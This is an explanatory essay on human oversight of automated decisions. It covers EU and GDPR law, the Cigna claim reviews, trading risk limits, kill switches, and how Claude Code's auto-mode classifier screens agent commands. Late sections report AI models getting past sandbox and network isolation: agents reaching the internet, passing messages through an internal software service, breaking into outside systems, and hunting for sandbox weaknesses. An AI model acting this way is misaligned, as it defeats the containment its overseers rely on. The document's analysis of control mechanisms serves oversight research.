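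Paragraph 5 does require people to decide first when a system is used for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Requiring both to agree protects people against false matches. If each checker wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, which is unlikely, both would confirm only 4%. The rule also blocks some correct matches. If each checker wrongly rejected 10% of them, again independently, 19% would fail to get two confirmations.

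The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Someone can lose their liberty because of a false match in those fields, so the exception covers some of the cases where a second opinion matters most.

### What deployers must do, and from when

A provider can't control who oversees its system in use. Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which gives auditors records to examine.

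The duty is vague about staffing. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. An agency with 20 trained reviewers could say it complies while giving them 12 seconds per claim. A regulator could answer that reviewers with no time to read lack the necessary support. The regulator's interpretation seems better, but the text is ambiguous.

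None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk rules, which include Articles 14 and 26, were originally due to apply to the listed uses, such as credit scoring and public benefits, from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

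Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply get more time. A bank that uses a credit-scoring model first sold before December 2027 may never have to comply unless the model's design changes significantly. The exemption also covers units of the same model sold after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so a benefits agency could have more than three and a half years from now.

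A training duty applies today, but the Omnibus softened it. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Corrêa and colleagues had cited the Act's investment in AI literacy as one of its answers to the objection that supervisors know too little to challenge a machine.

### When a score counts as the decision

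Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is already in force and comes closer to requiring that a person decide. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Laux and Ruschemeier list three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore sometimes allows an appeal instead of a prior human decision.

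Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks scores that estimate how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. If only the bank's refusal of a loan counted as a decision, SCHUFA could argue that its scores were just preparation for that decision and that Article 22 did not apply to them.

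The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. As Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports, the court noted that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases, and it saw a risk that companies would otherwise circumvent Article 22. After the ruling, the test is how much the score influences the outcome, even if a bank employee formally makes the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. They also doubt that SCHUFA's scoring counts as AI under the Act, so a system can fall outside Article 14 and still come under Article 22.

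"Strongly" is hard to measure. Two loan officers might each follow the score in 98% of cases, even though one reads every file and usually agrees, while the other never opens a file and overrides at random. If the score is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would also follow it in 98% of cases. A court therefore can't tell the two officers apart by their rate of agreement. It would need to know what each of them read and why they departed from the score, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision.

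The Commission proposed changing the wording of Article 22 in a separate set of amendments to the GDPR. The digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) that a compromise text under discussion among member states appeared to have dropped the change.

California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, are more specific about what the person has to do. A decision on a matter such as a loan or a job counts as having human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the technology's output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The loan officer who never opens a file fails this test. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use the technology without such a person must tell consumers about it and generally let them opt out. In many cases they can replace the opt-out with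 an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. An investigator can check whether an employee had the training and the authority, but it is harder to establish whether the employee reviewed anything.

### Proving that oversight works

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but gives almost no guidance on how to prove that they do. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, and that one wrong decision can't show that bias caused the error. An investigator would need to examine many decisions, and re-running the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. The experts could use time stamps to identify a reviewer who spends 12 seconds on a claim, but not one who leaves each claim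 open for two minutes without reading it.

An investigator also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues about a tool that selects job candidates. Its provider promises that the selection rate for women will be at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool picks three women and four men, a ratio of 75%. A supervisor who lets the list through may have deferred to the machine, or may have reasonably judged that a difference of one person proves nothing. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on ratios like this, so it may not give a clear answer either. Finding the right decision is easier where the rules are exact, as in much of a benefits system, because an expert can work out the correct result.

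Some systems may fall outside the high-risk rules because a person is supposed to be involved. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider conclude from its own assessment that a system for one of the listed uses isn't high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a tool even when it is only meant to support them. A provider that expects people to review the output properly is then exempt from the duty to help them do so.

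Laux and Ruschemeier themselves offer a reasonable reply to these criticisms. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a provider whose warnings have no effect has not complied. They also think Article 26(2) plausibly obliges deployers to make supervisors aware of automation bias, to the extent that deployers control causes such as workload and training. Technical standards could supply the detail by requiring organisations to follow current research on how people work with AI. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would provide the best evidence, but they expect little support for imposing that cost on every high-risk system, so they suggest a checklist verified by psychologists as a cheaper alternative.

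AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, published a non-binding guide that recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether its users trust it too much. Forced errors, like planted ones, would let an organisation estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch, and a regulator could ask to see that figure. The guide also recommends assessing what staff have learned from training, and it refers to prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The Omnibus adds Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

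Training is less certain to help. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews quotes Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, who says that judges are highly trained in their own work but there is little research on how to improve their use of AI advice. A deployer could therefore appoint experienced, well-trained people in good faith and still not know whether they could supervise the machine competently.

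Standards and deployer duties could fill the gap, but only if they require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Otherwise, a deployer can give reviewers training and authority and never discover that they miss most errors. This seriously weakens the law as a safety measure. It matters less to the argument from appeal, because an official who would miss a rare error among thousands of claims may still give one claimant a fair hearing. Sceptics such as Ben Green, who surveyed policies that require human oversight, doubt that people can do the supervisory job these laws give them.

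## The view that required human review gives false assurance

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that people can't do the checking that human oversight laws expect of them, and that this expectation makes it easier for governments to adopt bad systems. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on American risk-scoring tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so his criticism applies to reviewers and not to auditors.

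### What the policies ask of people

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. An organization can avoid such a restriction by having an employee merely sign off on the decisions. Green also points out that the rules don't cover many of the most disputed systems, such as the risk scores shown to American judges, because a person already makes the final decision. Twelve of the laws let people ask for human review after an automated decision, but that review, like other appeals, may come too late.

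Fourteen documents say the person must keep the discretion to depart from the machine's advice. Green replies that people use this discretion badly. He cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice, and evidence that judges often override recommendations to release defendants. But he also cites a study of a Pennsylvania child welfare office whose staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

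The other seven call for "meaningful" involvement, but none of them defines it precisely. Green finds three requirements in them: a reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information. Most reviewers in high-stakes settings can already disagree, and he doubts that this ability helps. In some studies, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

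Green traces these failures to Bainbridge's point that staff have to judge a machine their employer bought because it outperforms them. How serious this is depends on whether staff can check the machine's output. A benefits official can look up whether a claimant was in hospital, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years.

### Review in seconds

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software, called PxDx, checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which the company would pay for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor for refusal. Former employees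 said that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

Doctors need 100 hours to refuse 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each, and would need 10,000 hours at two minutes each. The speed also made the refusals profitable. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would let it refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. According to former executives, refusing a claim through ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, which is more than the refusal would have saved.

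Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and denies nobody care, because the review comes after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". ProPublica's figures don't show how many refusals were wrong.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the six plaintiffs had not identified the specific plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*. He also agreed with Cigna that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's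 *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. The other three could pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The judge did not decide whether the doctors had actually reviewed anything. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). A second class action over PxDx continues in Connecticut.

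The other case is from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an account of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The magazine also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would be 3,700 of 37,000 people. Checking the target's sex could catch such an error only when the system had marked a woman.

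The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The officers were anonymous and the military gave no review times in its statement, so outsiders can't settle the dispute from these two accounts.

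### Who takes the blame

Green's other criticism is that a promise of human review makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The contradiction doesn't quite hold, since a score could properly affect other cases even though it made no difference in this one. His stronger point is that the court answered doubts about the score's accuracy by relying on judges' discretion, without evidence that judges could correct its errors.

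The reviewer is also easy to blame when something goes wrong. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. Their chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. If a detective caught 90% of its false matches and never rejected a true one, about 70% of the matches they confirmed would still be false. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

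*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

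Elish explains that certification adds to the problem because regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Any failure after that is officially the pilot's.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the operators had no way of knowing about the fault, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had blamed the manufacturer. Her examples are a few famous accidents, so they show how blame can shift but not how often. She also deals with public perception more than legal liability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that when assigning responsibility, UK and EU law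 should take account of what different oversight arrangements can achieve, because many failures are outside the overseer's control.

### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize lawmakers for adding a person to automated systems without saying what the person is for. They take no side on whether people or machines should decide. One common mistake, they argue, is to expect a combined system to have the strengths of both, when it may instead combine a person's slowness and bias with a machine's rigidity. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that go back to 1951.

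They distinguish nine jobs, which the invented benefits agency can illustrate:

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and results that don't suit the case | Grant a claim that the software wrongly refused |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halt decisions after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | Explain a refusal |
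| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | Meet a claimant before cutting off their income |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Take responsibility for a wrong refusal |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | Appear on a form as the reviewer |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Hold a large batch of refusals overnight |
| Warm body | Keep a job | Stay in a post that software could fill |
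| Interface | Connect the system to its users | Help claimants use the online form |

One person may have several of these jobs, and each needs a different test. A catch rate measures how well an official corrects errors, but not whether she treats claimants with respect. Delay is a drawback if her job is to correct errors, but the aim if her job is to slow decisions down. By ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors were mostly stand-ins. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to choose the job openly and then regulate the technology, training and organisation around it, drawing on experience with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

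### How supervising wears down the supervisor

A reviewer with a clear job may still get worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because using AI agents erodes skill, much as Bainbridge described in plant operators. Even some experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

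Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train or evaluate agents partly on whether users approve their work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careless approval even more likely.

There is limited evidence that relying on AI does lasting damage to reviewers' skills. Some of it consists of developers' own accounts of losing attention, and some comes from people who used AI to write essays, which is different from checking an AI system's work. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes more relevant experiments, in which people came to rely more on AI systems that gave direct answers and then missed even obvious errors. But they may have missed those errors because they were less vigilant, which a break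 or a warning might fix, rather than because they had lost skill.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and for the organisations that deploy agents. Developers can have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so that users review them together. Organisations can schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume. They can also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, although this is a form of workplace surveillance.

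Several of these remedies slow decisions down. If a benefits official must form her own view before seeing the software's recommendation, she has to read the whole claim, and the agency loses much of the speed it bought the software for. Another remedy, keeping the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from approval, doesn't suit a programmer who supervises their own coding agent.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, but an agent takes actions, and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds.

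### Evidence before adoption

Green wants an agency to justify a high-stakes system in writing before adopting it, rather than simply remove the reviewer and let the algorithm run alone. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm could make most or all decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

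If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency must also show that the oversight works. Green suggests laboratory tests, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would approve or reject the proposal. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

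This process delays the launch but does not slow live decisions. It is harder to do for accurate systems. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a test with 1,000 ordinary cases contains about 20 errors. A reviewer who catches ten of them could have a true catch rate from about 30% to 70%. Planting extra errors would narrow that range but probably inflate the catch rate.

### The case for keeping the reviewer

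The best reply to the sceptics is that we can learn little from 1.2-second reviews about what doctors could do with enough time, and that organisations set the pace. According to an article reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' group, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 also allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve expensive treatment in advance, and medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. On this view, Cigna needed more doctors or fewer refusals.

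Removing human review can also make errors much more common. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, software that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them. If the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, the reviewers must have stopped at least 94% of the false accusations. The groups probably weren't alike, so the true figure could be lower. A 44% error rate is still terrible, but the comparison suggests that review does some good. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud decision.

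Appeals also require people. Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, who is himself a doctor. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read van Terheyden's record and found that the test had been justified.

Green could accept much of this reply, but he would keep a system out of use until its owner shows that the review works, while defenders of review would keep the reviewer and improve the job. Green's rule is safer where the reviewer's purpose is to catch errors, because an organisation that automated to save time has little reason to pay for careful reading. It is less suited to appeals, which can be worth having even if they don't make the system more accurate overall. But appeals can't replace review before the decision if few people use them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which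 would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals without proper review.

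## The view that people should set limits and be able to stop the system

Market regulators and many engineers would rather people decided beforehand what the system may never do, because nobody could read every order in a modern share market. Software then enforces these limits at machine speed, while people watch for anything unexpected and keep a stop control, often called a kill switch. Bainbridge came close to this view when she asked for reliable automatic responses to failures that unfold within seconds.

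The benefits agency's software normally refuses about 100 claims every ten minutes, and the faulty update described earlier adds 10 wrong refusals a minute. The agency could set a limit in advance that pauses the software once it has refused more than 150 claims in the last ten minutes. The software would then pause about five minutes after the fault began, with about 50 people wrongly refused instead of 600. Chance alone would rarely push the total above 130, so the limit would seldom stop a system that was working properly. Officials could take weeks to choose the limit, and the software would still apply it instantly.

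### One order through the checks

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection, to have controls that limit the financial risk. The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard for investment firms that trade by algorithm.

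Suppose a fund's algorithm sends its broker an order to buy 2,000 shares at $50 each. The broker's software checks that the fund may trade this share, then compares the order's price with the market price. If the order were mistakenly priced at $500, a price collar, which blocks orders outside a set range, would reject it. An order for two million shares would exceed the maximum size. Both sets of rules require price and size checks before an order reaches the exchange.

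A runaway program could pass all of these checks by sending thousands of ordinary orders, so the rules also require brokers to look at orders together. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires the broker to reject apparent duplicates and any order that would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital threshold. The EU standard caps the number of messages a firm can send to an exchange. It also requires a throttle that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on.

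These running totals matter most when software fails quickly. A faulty algorithm might send 100 orders a second, each worth $900,000 and within the size limit. A credit limit of $20 million would block the 23rd order, less than a quarter of a second after the fault began. Without that limit, the algorithm could send 500 orders worth $450 million in the five seconds the EU standard allows a firm's monitoring system to produce an alert. The supervisor would still have to understand the alert and act on it. A failure of this kind cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

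Neither set of rules specifies the price, size or credit limits. The American rule requires "appropriate" thresholds, and the EU standard requires firms to block orders of an "uncommonly large" size, so each firm has to choose its own numbers. A tighter limit catches more errors but also blocks more good orders, a trade-off that reviewers face too. The *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, describes periodic tests of the controls, on which the firm's chief executive bases a yearly certification.

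It also matters who can relax a limit. The American rule generally requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer can't loosen one that is blocking its orders. The EU standard lets a firm submit a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. This adds human review, but only for the few orders that hit a limit. A warning that the trader can dismiss is a much weaker safeguard. In 2022, a mistyped order at Citigroup got past several such warnings.

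Once the fund's order is in the market, the EU standard requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who are independent of that trader to monitor it in real time. Alerts about possible market manipulation can wait until the next trading day. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify which algorithm and which trader or client sent each one, so staff can stop one faulty algorithm and leave the rest running. But cancelling orders won't undo the purchase if the broker has already bought the 2,000 shares.

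### Price bands and trading pauses

A broker's limits apply only to the orders it handles. Exchanges therefore set limits for everyone, because if many firms sell at once, the price can collapse even while each firm stays within its own limits.

After the crash of May 2010, American exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares. For large companies, the band for most of the day was 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade the share below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes, then reopens with an auction that matches buy and sell orders at a single price. The pause gives traders minutes rather than seconds to find out whether the price change reflects real news.

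The band follows the average, so it catches sudden moves but not steady ones. A share that fell by 1.5% a minute would stay about 4% below its five-minute average and never reach the band, though it would lose more than a third of its value in half an hour. A second mechanism compares the whole market with the previous day's close, so a slow fall counts in full. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading in all American shares for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Falls of 7% stopped trading four times in March 2020.

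European exchanges have similar duties. Under EU rules reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service, they must limit how many orders each member sends per second, have mechanisms to manage volatility, and be able to suspend a member or cancel its unexecuted orders. Their monitoring systems must also produce alerts within five seconds. According to the legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, alerts must be as close to instantaneous as technically possible to be effective.

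### Limits on AI agents

Coding agents have similar controls. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes deny rules, which let a user or organisation forbid particular tools or commands. Claude Code enforces them in every mode, even the one that otherwise skips permission prompts. A deny rule against deleting branches on the shared server would have blocked the agent's command in the earlier example, even if no one was watching. Another mode, meant for locked-down scripts, blocks almost any action that would normally need a person's approval and wasn't approved in advance, so the program never waits for an answer.

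Anthropic recommends the mode that skips prompts only for isolated containers and virtual machines, which are closed-off environments where an agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the computer. Isolation works roughly like a credit limit on a trading program, capping the damage without anyone having to predict the mistake. It works only if the environment holds nothing valuable and has no route out, so a container with a working password for the company's main database doesn't protect that database.

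By default, Claude Code still needs a person's approval in every mode before it runs a command it recognises as deleting critical files or folders, although users can turn this safeguard off in the mode that skips other prompts. When an organisation blocks the agent from reading files outside its working folders, the program also prompts the user before running commands that are too complicated for it to trace, so a wrong guess leads to an unnecessary prompt rather than a leaked file.

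The case for sending only irreversible actions to a person depends on how rare they are. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's study of agent autonomy suggested, a supervisor would get eight requests in a run of 1,000 actions and could read each one. The agent could take the rest without asking, and people could repair any mistakes afterwards. But the software has to recognise an irreversible action before it happens, and the actions in the study were classified after the fact. Software could easily recognise sending an email, but it might miss a change to a settings file that causes a later program to delete its backups.

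### From approving to interrupting

In the same study, experienced users skipped approvals more often than beginners, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", rather than approving every action.

The rise in interruptions is weaker support for that conclusion than it first appears. Users who approve each action can object at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. If they turn the prompts off and object as often as before, they will interrupt more without being any more watchful. The comparison is also between newer and older accounts, and people who found the agent unreliable may have quit before gaining much experience.

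Both short and long turns are hard to watch. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user typically has less than a minute to step in. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, which is longer than most people can stay alert while watching a quiet display. People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who connected their own software to Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex.

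Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This kind of escalation is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone watching. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask needless questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

### A central stop control

A trading firm can cancel its orders because they all pass through known connections. But an AI laboratory may have thousands of jobs running in different researchers' programs, some of which may have no stop function. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places such controls among several layers of protection, from training to public release.

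Control Room stops a job by refusing it permission to use the model, rather than by shutting down the researcher's program. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. The next time that job asks the model for more output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because that software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to remove it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it until service returns.

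Much of the delay in stopping a system can come before anyone uses a stop control, as an incident on 20 September 2026 shows. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, a 2026 article in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that an agent in training, which should have had no internet access, exploited a misconfigured address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. Reducing the 35-second stop time to zero would have made almost no difference to that total. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff investigate afterwards.

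OpenAI also has a new monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stops the run if staff cannot clear the alert in that window, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A slow or absent supervisor then wastes computing time rather than reducing safety. In August 2026, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A legal duty to have a switch would achieve little unless it also specified how soon someone must notice that the switch is needed.

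### Unforeseen failures and harmful stops

The main objection to this view is that people can only set limits against failures they have imagined. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an American AI company. According to 日本時事新聞, the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for fetching software components. They reached the internet through the same service. Its designers had a good reason to let agents use it, and apparently nobody had considered that it could give them internet access.

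Such gaps are more likely to matter with capable agents, because these agents keep looking for them. OpenAI has described a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment so it could finish a task, where earlier models had given up. The company argues that checking individual actions is no longer enough for agents that work for hours or days, because a series of permitted steps can add up to something nobody would have allowed.

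Defenders of limits can reply that a good limit doesn't need to anticipate the cause of a failure. A credit limit stops a runaway algorithm whether the cause is a mistyped number or a bad update. At the benefits agency, a smaller fault that added two wrong refusals a minute would never trip the ten-minute limit, and would harm 960 people a day. But a second limit of 5,100 refusals over any eight working hours, when 4,800 is normal, would catch it after two and a half hours and about 300 wrong refusals. This reply works for harm that software can count, such as money lost or claims refused, but less well for a stolen password or a misleading report, which may not change any total until much later.

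Stopping can also do harm. A trading firm often buys one asset and sells a related one to balance the risk, so a halt between the two trades leaves it exposed. Cancelling many orders can itself unsettle a market. A coding agent halted while moving a database may leave half the records in each place. Families wait for money whenever the benefits software pauses, even when the surge in refusals that prompted the pause turns out to be genuine. OpenAI can let all its frontier research stop if Control Room fails because it would mainly lose time, but a hospital couldn't let its patient monitors stop that way.

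The remedy is to plan the shutdown of a system as carefully as its limits. The European Commission requires trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, to have another way of managing the orders and positions left behind, and to test these arrangements every year. The benefits agency could pause refusals but keep paying approved claims. Bainbridge's advice not to build the process still applies where failure would be unacceptable and no reliable automatic response exists.

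Even well-chosen limits don't catch ordinary errors. If the benefits agency's software gets 2% of its decisions wrong, it makes 120 mistakes an hour, and the total number of refusals may still look normal. Limits can keep a failure from becoming catastrophic, but someone or something has to check individual decisions to find those 120 claims.

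## The view that machines should check machines

The benefits agency's 20 reviewers can't read every claim to find the software's 120 mistakes an hour, but another program could. Suppose this program checks all 6,000 claims an hour and flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. It would send reviewers 390 claims an hour, of which 96 would contain errors. At two minutes each, those 390 claims would occupy 13 reviewers, and the other 5,610 would go through without waiting for a person. Reviewers would also find an error in about one claim in four instead of one in 50, so they would be less likely to get used to finding nothing.

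Supporters of this arrangement argue that only software can inspect every action as fast as the system acts. People would choose the standard, test the checker and decide the cases it escalates. The testing matters because no person would review the 24 errors an hour that the checker missed.

Some machine checkers are trained models that estimate whether an action is acceptable. Others are small conventional programs that check a proof the system supplies and reject any output whose proof fails.

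### One command through auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode uses a judging model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. In the earlier example, the agent's command to delete old branches from the shared server would go through a fixed series of checks, which Anthropic describes in its documentation.

Claude Code first looks for a permission rule that covers the command. A deny rule would block it, an ask rule would prompt the user, and an allow rule would usually let it run. Auto mode sets aside very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. If no rule applies, Claude Code approves most actions that only read data and most edits to files in the working folder, which the user can review later through version control. This command deletes branches on a server, so it fits neither category and goes to the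 classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, except simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad command, or the results of earlier commands, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate probe scans incoming files and web pages for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any. But without the earlier results, the classifier can't check some of the details in a command. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

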